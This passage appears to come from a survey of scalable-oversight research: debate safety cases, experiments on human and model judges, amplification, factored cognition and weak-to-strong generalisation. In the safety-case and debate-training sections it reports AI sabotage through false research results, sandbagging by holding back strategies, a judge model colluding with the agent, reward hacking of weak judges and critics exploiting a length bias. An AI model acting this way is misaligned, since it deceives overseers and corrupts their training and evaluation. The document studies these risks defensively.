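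*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on this kind of training. The paper, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then returns something like a research paper.

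| What the developer must show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate well | The agent holds back winning strategies, so training never reinforces them |
| Good debating leads to mostly correct answers | Arguments are unstable or misleading, or judges make systematic errors |
| The agent remains as honest in use as in training | Its behaviour changes when it meets new tasks |
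| A small share of wrong answers cannot cause great harm | The wrong answers form part of a coordinated plan |

The proofs about debate mainly support part of the second row. Irving asks separately whether a full debate, with every branch explored and judged, would be safe, and whether training on single branches leads to the same result. Systematic human bias can make a full debate unsafe, however good the training method is.

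Buhl and colleagues describe one way a full debate can go wrong even if people judge each claim well. A debater might change the meaning of a word between subclaims. For instance, one subclaim might call a drug safe because small doses are harmless, while another assumes that "safe" means harmless at any dose. A person who sees only the final claim may never notice the switch. Experts may also recognise some truths from long experience but be unable to defend them step by step, so an honest debater could not establish them.

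For the third row, Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the agent through debate while it is in use. This works only if a few mistakes are tolerable in the meantime, so the agent has no outside connection. They don't yet know how to guarantee that an agent isn't holding back strategies during training, which they consider a major gap.

Human time is expensive, so in practice a model that imitates human judges would decide most debates. The developer would then have to show both that people judge well and that the model copies them faithfully. A capable enough model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training.

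Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, but they think limiting systematic errors will be among the hardest parts of the argument. Researchers can hold trial debates in mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers, though judges who do well there may do worse on questions nobody can check. For those questions, researchers can look for known biases in the verdicts, but this would miss any bias not yet identified.

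## How well do people and weaker models judge debates?

The proofs about debate assume a judge who seldom gets a small claim wrong. To test whether real judges are nearly that reliable, researchers stage debates about questions with known answers and count how often the judge picks the correct one. A judge may score well by already knowing the answers, so researchers compare the results with how well judges do without a debate.

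### What the experiments compare

The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. They intended this as a worst case of RLHF, where a system may learn to sound truthful to people who can't tell whether it is. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the consultant defend the answer it had worked out itself.

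Whether debate appears to help can depend on the baseline. Suppose a judge believes everything she hears, and the consultant's own answers are right 74 percent of the time. She will be right 74 percent of the time if the consultant chooses which side to argue, but only 50 percent if a coin toss decides. Debate therefore has an easier baseline to beat when the consultant must sometimes argue for the wrong answer. Some researchers also have the judge answer alone, which shows whether debate or consultancy helps at all.

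Experiments also differ in what puts the judge at a disadvantage.

| The judge's disadvantage | How researchers create it | What she must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Only the debaters can read the source text, and they quote from it | Draw the right conclusion from evidence the two sides selected |
| Less ability | She sees the whole problem but is a weaker model | Check an objection that she would not have found herself |
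| A false belief | She starts out wrong about the topic | Change her mind when the evidence is against her |
| Practised opponents | The debaters train to win her vote | Stay accurate as they learn what persuades her |

A judge who hasn't read a story may be just as clever as the debaters who have. Judging such debates correctly is therefore weak evidence that people could follow reasoning more advanced than their own.

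### Why the earlier results disagree

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues held debates of one or two turns about hard reading-comprehension questions. The debates did not improve judges' accuracy, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5 percent of the story. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies.

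Each judge received a score of

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she gave the correct answer at the end and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who gives both answers even odds and stops at once scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies, so the average judge would have done better to give up immediately than to question a consultant.

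Some of the mistakes look avoidable. Judges ended a third of the debates they got wrong after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could answer the argument that had persuaded them. In 46 percent of the debates they got wrong, including some of the same ones, the honest debater didn't use an important piece of evidence.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at deceiving judges. In consultancies, judges were right 74 percent of the time when GPT-4 defended the right answer and 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong one. When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right only 60 percent of the time. Debate protects judges from skilled deception, so it couldn't help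 much against GPT-4.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped judges who couldn't see the text, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. According to Carro and colleagues, debate there had little benefit over letting the judge answer alone. Debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

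These findings are less contradictory than they seem. A debater can help a judge who can't see the text by quoting the decisive sentence, but if she can already see everything, the debate has to improve her reasoning, which is harder. The debaters' skill also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that the overseeing side did better in debates as its general capability rose, while the deceiving side's performance stayed about the same.

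### Can a debate correct a false belief?

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiments had no strong opinions about the stories. Real evaluators often do have opinions, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

Carro and colleagues therefore recorded what people believed before the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten developments in science and technology, and collected 507 human decisions across five experiments. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. When too many participants held one view, the researchers randomly excluded some of them, so that about half the people in most experiments started with the false belief.

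Each person then chose between two specific claims. In the aircraft example, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioning a single copy in a consultancy, the person chose again.

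| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate about the claim (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate about a related claim (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, majority vote of three (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, vote weighted by confidence (72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 percent is statistically significant, but 57.6 percent is close to chance on a question with two options. Of the 92 people, 53 were right, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. The gain also looks large because the group started below chance. If everyone had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, accuracy would still have risen to about 50 percent.

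The pattern of changes is better evidence that the debate helped. If people had chosen at random after the debate, about half of the 38 who were right at the start would have switched to the wrong answer. Only four did, while 19 of the 54 who were wrong switched to the right one. Even so, most people with the false general belief still chose the false claim. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, while accuracy among those with the true general belief rose from 62 to 70 percent.

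Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100 without making them more accurate, which is worrying in an evaluator. However, 48 of the 80 people in that experiment had started with the true general belief, so they had less to correct. The difference between the final scores of 57.6 and 48.8 percent could also have arisen by chance in groups of this size.

### Do several judges do better than one?

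Carro and colleagues got the best human result, 65.3 percent correct, by combining individual judgments into group votes afterwards. They grouped people who had read the same debate and gave more weight to those who reported more confidence. The weighted vote was right in 47 of 72 groups, two more than a simple majority vote.

Weighted voting did not remove the influence of shared beliefs. The vote was right 86 percent of the time when most members of a group had started with the true general belief, but only 44 percent of the time when most had started with the false one.

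More confident judges were right more often. Among all the people who judged alone or before a group discussion, 61 percent chose the true claim, compared with 74 percent of those who reported a confidence of at least 75. Group discussion did not improve accuracy. People who took part in one were right 63 percent of the time before it and 62 percent after.

### When the judge is another model

Carro and colleagues also had several models judge the same debates. In some tests the models used what they already knew, and in others the researchers told them to hold either the true or the false general belief. Bold figures mark statistically significant changes.

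| Judge | Own knowledge, before → after | Assigned belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | **84.9% → 90.4%** | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | **50.3% → 60.1%** |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | **53.8% → 60.9%** |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The accuracy of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 percent to 47.5 percent after it read the debates, which suggests that it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. The larger models mostly knew the facts beforehand, so they had little to learn from the debates.

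The results with assigned beliefs are hard to interpret. Each model had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been unpersuaded, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective. The second explanation doesn't apply to a person who is wrong about supersonic aircraft, because no one assigned them that belief.

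Shared errors troubled panels of models just as they did groups of people. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 49 percent of the time after reading a debate and 44 percent after the researchers made them reach a consensus. When consensus was optional, judges who disagreed with the majority changed their answer three times as often as judges in the majority. Outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer in 26 percent of cases, while those who were wrong corrected theirs in 18 percent.

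Variety among the judges seemed to help. On panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. The judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety made the difference. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain.

### The critic must know more, and the judge must check

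Elasky and colleagues studied what makes a debate helpful to a model judge. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. The judge, a weaker model, saw the problem and both arguments, then accepted or rejected the solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require finding the rule behind patterns on a grid.

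The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. For each verdict, "right" or "wrong",

F₁ = 2 × times the judge gave the verdict correctly / (times the judge gave it + times it was true).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". If 60.8 percent of solutions are right and the judge accepts every solution, accuracy is 60.8 percent. F1 is 2 × 60.8/(100 + 60.8) = 0.756 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so macro-F1 is only 0.378.

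The table shows how much better judges did with debate than with consultancy. The accuracy figures come from a later account by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The last column gives the share of sampled correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Gain in accuracy (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
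|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 10.9 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 10.8 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0 | 7.6 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4 | 1.3 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 0.6 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen models fell from 14 points to 7.3, because the judge did better in consultancy. Where debate helped, judges mainly became less likely to accept wrong solutions. This is the more valuable improvement for training, since accepting a wrong solution rewards bad work.

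Two conditions separated the pairings. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. With gpt-oss the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and with the smallest Qwen judge it was only 0.7 points better. In both pairings, judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. Because the two conditions failed in the same pairings, and there were only five pairings in total, the experiment can't show how much each condition matters.

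An earlier version of the same post by Elasky and colleagues describes a debate that worked. The task was to build a tree of n connected points whose subtree sizes add up to s, where a point's subtree is the point and everything below it. The proposer's program treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when one point is at the top and all the others hang directly from it. The top point then has a subtree of size n, and each of the other n − 1 points has a subtree of size 1.

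Without the critic, the judge had tried the sample cases and accepted the program. After reading the objection, it worked out the minimum for itself and tested n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible total is 5, so the request is impossible, but the program would have accepted it. The judge therefore rejected the solution. It only had to confirm a small piece of arithmetic, not solve the task or think of the objection.

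In another debate, the critic correctly said that a program failed at n = 0, where it would print 4 because it had no special rule for that case. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks that included a nonexistent special rule for n = 0, and confidently dismissed the objection. A better critic wouldn't have helped, because this one had already found the flaw and stated it plainly.

Even the successful judges may have relied more on the critic than on their own checks. In the later account, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 88 percent when the critic was right and 47 percent when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, although the problems the critic got wrong were probably also harder. If they are right, the gains come mostly from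 consulting a better-informed model and would vanish if that model were deceptive.

The experiment didn't test that danger, because the critic could agree with the proposer and nobody had to defend a falsehood. A commenter on the post said the setup sounded less like adversarial debate than like a grader with extra help, and the researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats cooperation as an advantage. It argues that adversarial persuasion requires a very capable judge, and proposes that AIs instead work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify.

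The later account adds mathematics, bringing the total to five successes in eight combinations of models and subject. One of the new successes is doubtful, because the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The debate only avoided the harm that the consultancy's one-sided defence caused. In the stronger pairings, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

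### What happens when debaters train to win?

The experiments so far used debaters that had not practised against the judge. Training gives debaters many chances to learn what a judge gets wrong. An early attempt at such training did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) improved judges' accuracy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* by training a model to debate copies of itself about stories the judge could not read.

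In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward, r, was the share of "correct" votes. In debate, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the vote and earned 1 − r. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

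Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, as it learned to win over the judge with wrong answers. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent in the baseline and 77.3 percent for a model that trained on the answer key. Debate therefore closed

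(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45 percent

of the gap. Two percentage points is a small gain. The researchers consider the stability more important, because without an answer key nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

Debate mattered more when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and letting the first model reply to the critic slowed it further. With that reply, the trained model was nearly as accurate as one that had trained with the normal judge and no reply. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training even though they did not improve the one-off verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' study.

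A critic can also learn to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which training with debate made solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections. In their own first trials, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting the critic to 150 words prevented this but left it less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers set limits like this one.

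The judge can also slow an honest critic's learning. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for judging solutions correctly, and it learned to do so. When they instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn what would persuade it.

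Part of the difficulty may be that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. In the theory of debate, exposing one false step is enough to win. In these experiments, a solution with a false step could still end in the right answer, so a judge who accepted the critic's objection might still have to solve the problem. Elasky and colleagues met the same obstacle in trial debates about mathematics, where models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense.

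## Can a hard task be split into steps that people do reliably?

The judge of a debate settles one small claim and leaves most of the argument unexamined. Amplification depends more on people's small judgements, because it builds the whole answer from them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks such as designing a transit system, which may be too large for one person to do or even evaluate.

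### How amplification works

A person, H, trains a model, X, by repeating four steps:

1. H takes a question and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current X answer the subquestions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give that combined answer directly.

At first X answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions H can answer without help. After that, H and several copies of X should do slightly better together than X does alone. Once X has caught up with that group, H has better assistants and can answer slightly harder questions.

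One of the test tasks amounts to following a trail through 64 numbered boxes, each containing the number of the box to visit next. The question is where the trail leads after, say, 32 moves. H can look up single moves, so two moves are easy. When X has learned to answer two-move questions, H can answer a four-move question by asking X where two moves lead, then where two more lead from there. If σᵏ(x) is the box reached from x after k moves, the rule is

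σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

Each doubling needs only this rule, so five rounds are enough to reach 32 moves, and H never follows the whole trail.

H also supplies the goal. When comparing two transit designs, H might ask about their cost, usefulness and risks, and then has to decide how much each matters. X learns these value judgements along with the facts.

In all five test tasks, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question and combine the results, because a second model learned to imitate H and did most of the splitting and combining. But H was a hand-written algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the tests give no evidence on whether people can split real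 tasks.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) applies a similar idea, called recursive reward modelling, to evaluation. People train a first agent with ordinary feedback, then use it to help them evaluate a more capable one, and so on. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives the example of a helper that specialises in traffic planning. This method requires people to judge well only when they have help, but they may also miss a flaw that the helper misses.

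### A tree of people consulting people

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes an ideal that this kind of training might approximate. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this process HCH, after the title, and considered it the best available way to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment".

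The tree works only if the questions get smaller, because if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody does any work. If questions refer back to one another in a circle, several sets of answers may fit the definition. A commenter imagined an answer that persuades whoever reads it to give the same answer, and Christiano agreed that designers would have to rule out bad solutions themselves.

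The same commenter asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That tree would contain about 1.1 billion people doing a total of three million years of work. Christiano guessed that they could start with no knowledge of calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity, at least if their messages could include pointers to other material. The commenter replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

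### How small errors add up

Amplification can take an AI far beyond its teachers only if hard tasks can be split into easier ones and people know where to split them. People must also do nearly every step correctly, and their few mistakes must not cause errors in all the work that depends on those steps.

When a task has many steps and all of them must succeed, people have to be extremely reliable at each one. If a task has s steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pˢ. Someone who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will almost never complete 1,000 steps without a mistake.

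Letting several such people vote on each step can help. For independent errors, the table uses Condorcet's formula for majority votes.

| Who decides each step | Each step is right | All 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 99% | 0.004% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 99.97% | 74% |
| Majority of five, independent errors | 99.999% | 99% |
| Majority of any size, identical errors | 99% | 0.004% |

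Real errors are a mix of both kinds. If one step in 10,000 contains a trap that catches nearly everyone, adding voters cannot raise the chance of completing 1,000 steps above about 90 percent. At that rate, a task with a million steps would almost certainly fail.

Errors also build up from one level of a tree to the next. A correct answer about 32 moves through the boxes requires two correct answers about 16 moves, so if X gets 1 percent of those wrong, nearly 2 percent of the combined answers may be wrong. Christiano and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy at each deeper level. In other tasks, a single error matters less. If someone misjudges one of 50 items in a railway budget, the total may still be close enough.

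### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) apply the arithmetic to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models asked for the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks, but failed with more.

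Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a relatively small model. It saw only the current position, the previous move and a description of the overall strategy. They sampled answers for each move until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote had a 99 percent chance of being right, a lead of three votes would give a 34 percent chance of getting every move right, and a lead of four would give 99 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1-mini made mistakes on far fewer than 1 percent of moves, so a lead of three was enough, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

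This depended on the copies making different mistakes. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two runs never failed at the same move. In the full run, some moves were unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers noticed that very long or badly formatted answers were often a sign of confusion, so they discarded them, which reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

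The experiment is good evidence that voting can control errors over a very long task. It doesn't test the other assumptions, because the researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and say that how best to split a task is an open question. Unlike economic policy, the Towers of Hanoi also has an exact rule for every move.

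### When people do the pieces

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested splitting with human participants. In its approach, called factored cognition, people solve a large problem in small pieces, and each person sees little of the whole. In the early experiments, participants split a task, gave the pieces to others and combined the results. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), any interesting task required an extremely large tree of subtasks. Ought switched to splitting the evaluation of answers, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

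In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to deceive her. She could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and another judge chose between their answers in the same way.

One of these trees grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after more than two months there was still no final answer. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but few of their strategies seemed likely to work elsewhere. Even skilled participants made avoidable mistakes, so Ought planned to have several people vote on each piece. Ought had not yet shown that the method was reliable. To keep the trees small, it also tried letting the experts agree on a single path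 to explore, much as in debate.

Ought (2020) then tried short arguments with a fixed structure. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, such as whether some quotations supported a subclaim, and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. The claim passed only if the judges' combined estimates supported every step.

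People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false claims, so it judged 69 percent of the claims correctly. This probably overstates its accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining estimates after seeing the results. Two other rules gave 59 and 55 percent.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and some of their errors were systematic. On most steps, their average estimate of the probability that the step was valid was above 50 percent, even when the claim was false. Averaging estimates from more judges would preserve this bias. The most successful rule instead let the most sceptical judges veto a step, accepting it only if nearly all judges thought it at least 23 percent likely to be valid.

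Some of the evidence could not be split into small pieces. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations describing them as "rich kids" and "brats". Details throughout the review suggested that the activists were adults, one of them a college graduate, but the second expert could not easily show this in a short quotation.

A smaller experiment, *solving math problems by relay*, also gave mixed evidence. For one problem about primes, a participant could write a fast primality test in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem. But the groups struggled to solve the problems, and it was unclear whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software.

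### Summarising books in parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise books, a task that is easier to divide. A program cuts a book into sections and the model summarises each one. The model then summarises groups of those summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the book. During training, people wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at every level. They judged each summary only against the section or summaries it was made from, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting judgements from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

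To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 percent scored 5. Some human summaries also received these scores. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events.

The summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single level because they accumulated errors from every level. A summary that repeats a false statement from the section summary below it can still deserve a high mark from someone who sees only that section summary. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks the heroine for her hand, and the wider chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model saw only the local passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues had included summaries of earlier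 sections as context, but this did not prevent such mistakes.

The study also provides the fairer test that Stiennon and colleagues had considered too expensive, because the same trained people wrote and ranked summaries. On single sections, a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and about as many comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect. So people's rankings could improve the model's summaries of single sections, but the combined summaries remained well below human quality.

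### When a model does the splitting

More recent studies let an AI split the task and give people the parts that are hard for it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks and answered each one with a confidence rating. People handled the subtasks rated below 80 percent, and the model combined the results into a final answer.

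Xu and colleagues tested this on the questions where the model was least confident. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that require a search, 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on a very hard academic exam. It did not rise on three tests of detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the subtasks covered the topic of a conversation but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The size of each gain is uncertain because there were only 122 test questions from eight sources.

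*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 416 people and 3,957 questions on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans. A version of the same method, using Google's Gemini, raised the accuracy of three-person votes from 62.5 to 64.5 percent. The gain came from questions that Gemini already got right when it answered alone. On questions that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent.

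This is a serious problem for a method meant to improve on the model. Before receiving help, people correctly answered some questions that Gemini got wrong, amounting to 13.2 percent of all questions, so their answers contained useful corrections. The subtasks seem to have replaced some of their independent errors with the model's. In one set of factual questions, Gemini had filled in 96 percent of the subtasks and left nothing blank in most sessions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers instead of contributing their own. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove that the assistance caused the change.

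Giving people the subtasks a model is uncertain about makes sense if its confidence is low where it is likely to be wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people were more accurate than the model only where its confidence was low. But when a model is confidently wrong about a subtask, this method directs people to other subtasks.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) splits a complex project into a tree of small decisions, which the user makes by choosing between options or ranking them. This requires less expertise when the decisions concern the user's own wishes, such as whether a website should have a shop. If a choice depends on hidden technical consequences, making it smaller does not make those consequences easier to see.

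### Can understanding be divided?

Some critics doubt that short pieces can add up to understanding. Summarizing a mystery novel section by section may leave out an early detail that seems trivial until the last chapter. Wu and colleagues give the related example of resentment that builds through many small incidents, each too minor for a chapter summary, although together they form one of the book's main themes.

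*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* applies this objection to safety. Suppose that each person in a tree carries out a small part of an advanced method for training AI systems, and nobody understands the method. Even if they all mean well and follow instructions correctly, none of them can tell whether the method is serving a good or harmful purpose. Their good intentions therefore don't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

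Christiano and colleagues reply that organisations already achieve things no individual could. They expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than employees, because copies have no competing interests and can work one after another. The collaboration can be inefficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies that together do only slightly better than one.

The comparison with organisations supports dividing work among people who have context. Engineers spend years learning their field and can consult colleagues, whereas someone in the tree may see one question for a few minutes. Splitting must also improve answers at least slightly in every round. If it stops helping at some level of difficulty, the model has no better answers to learn from beyond that level.

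Splitting texts more flexibly would answer part of the objection. The book summariser divided every text in the same fixed way, but a person who has finished a mystery could go back and ask what the murderer was doing in the second chapter. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to ask such questions. They doubt this would solve every case, since someone must suspect that a scattered theme exists before asking about it.

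Christiano and colleagues point out that splitting the task only produces the training answers, and that the trained model, X, can look at the whole problem and learn its own way of solving it. X might then notice a clue that the people missed. However, training would reward X for reproducing the people's combined answer, so a correct solution that relied on the clue would count as an error.

For tasks that are hard to split into steps, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision by field of expertise instead. Each expert sees the whole case but only rules out answers from their own field. A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's illness may still know that it isn't heart disease, and a model can learn from many such exclusions. Nobody has to understand the complete answer, but the experts must be right about what they exclude,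 and someone must first list the possible answers.

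## Why would a stronger model not copy its weaker teacher's mistakes?

Splitting a task helps only if people get nearly all the pieces right. But a strong model might learn a task even if people label whole examples and get many of them wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the people. The small model labelled examples for a much larger one, which usually became more accurate than its teacher.

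### Measuring what weak labels can teach

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task. Then have it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

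The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 72 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 60 percent. A student that copies its teacher exactly has a PGR of zero, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels has a PGR of 100 percent.

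A high PGR can be misleading if the student was already better than its teacher. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a teacher that scored 52.6 percent on general-knowledge questions and a student that scored 79.4 percent before any training. With a ceiling of 87.0, the student would have had a PGR of 78 percent without learning anything, so they measured progress from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's.

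Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
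| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and up to about 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size | Teaching through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student to write such replies |

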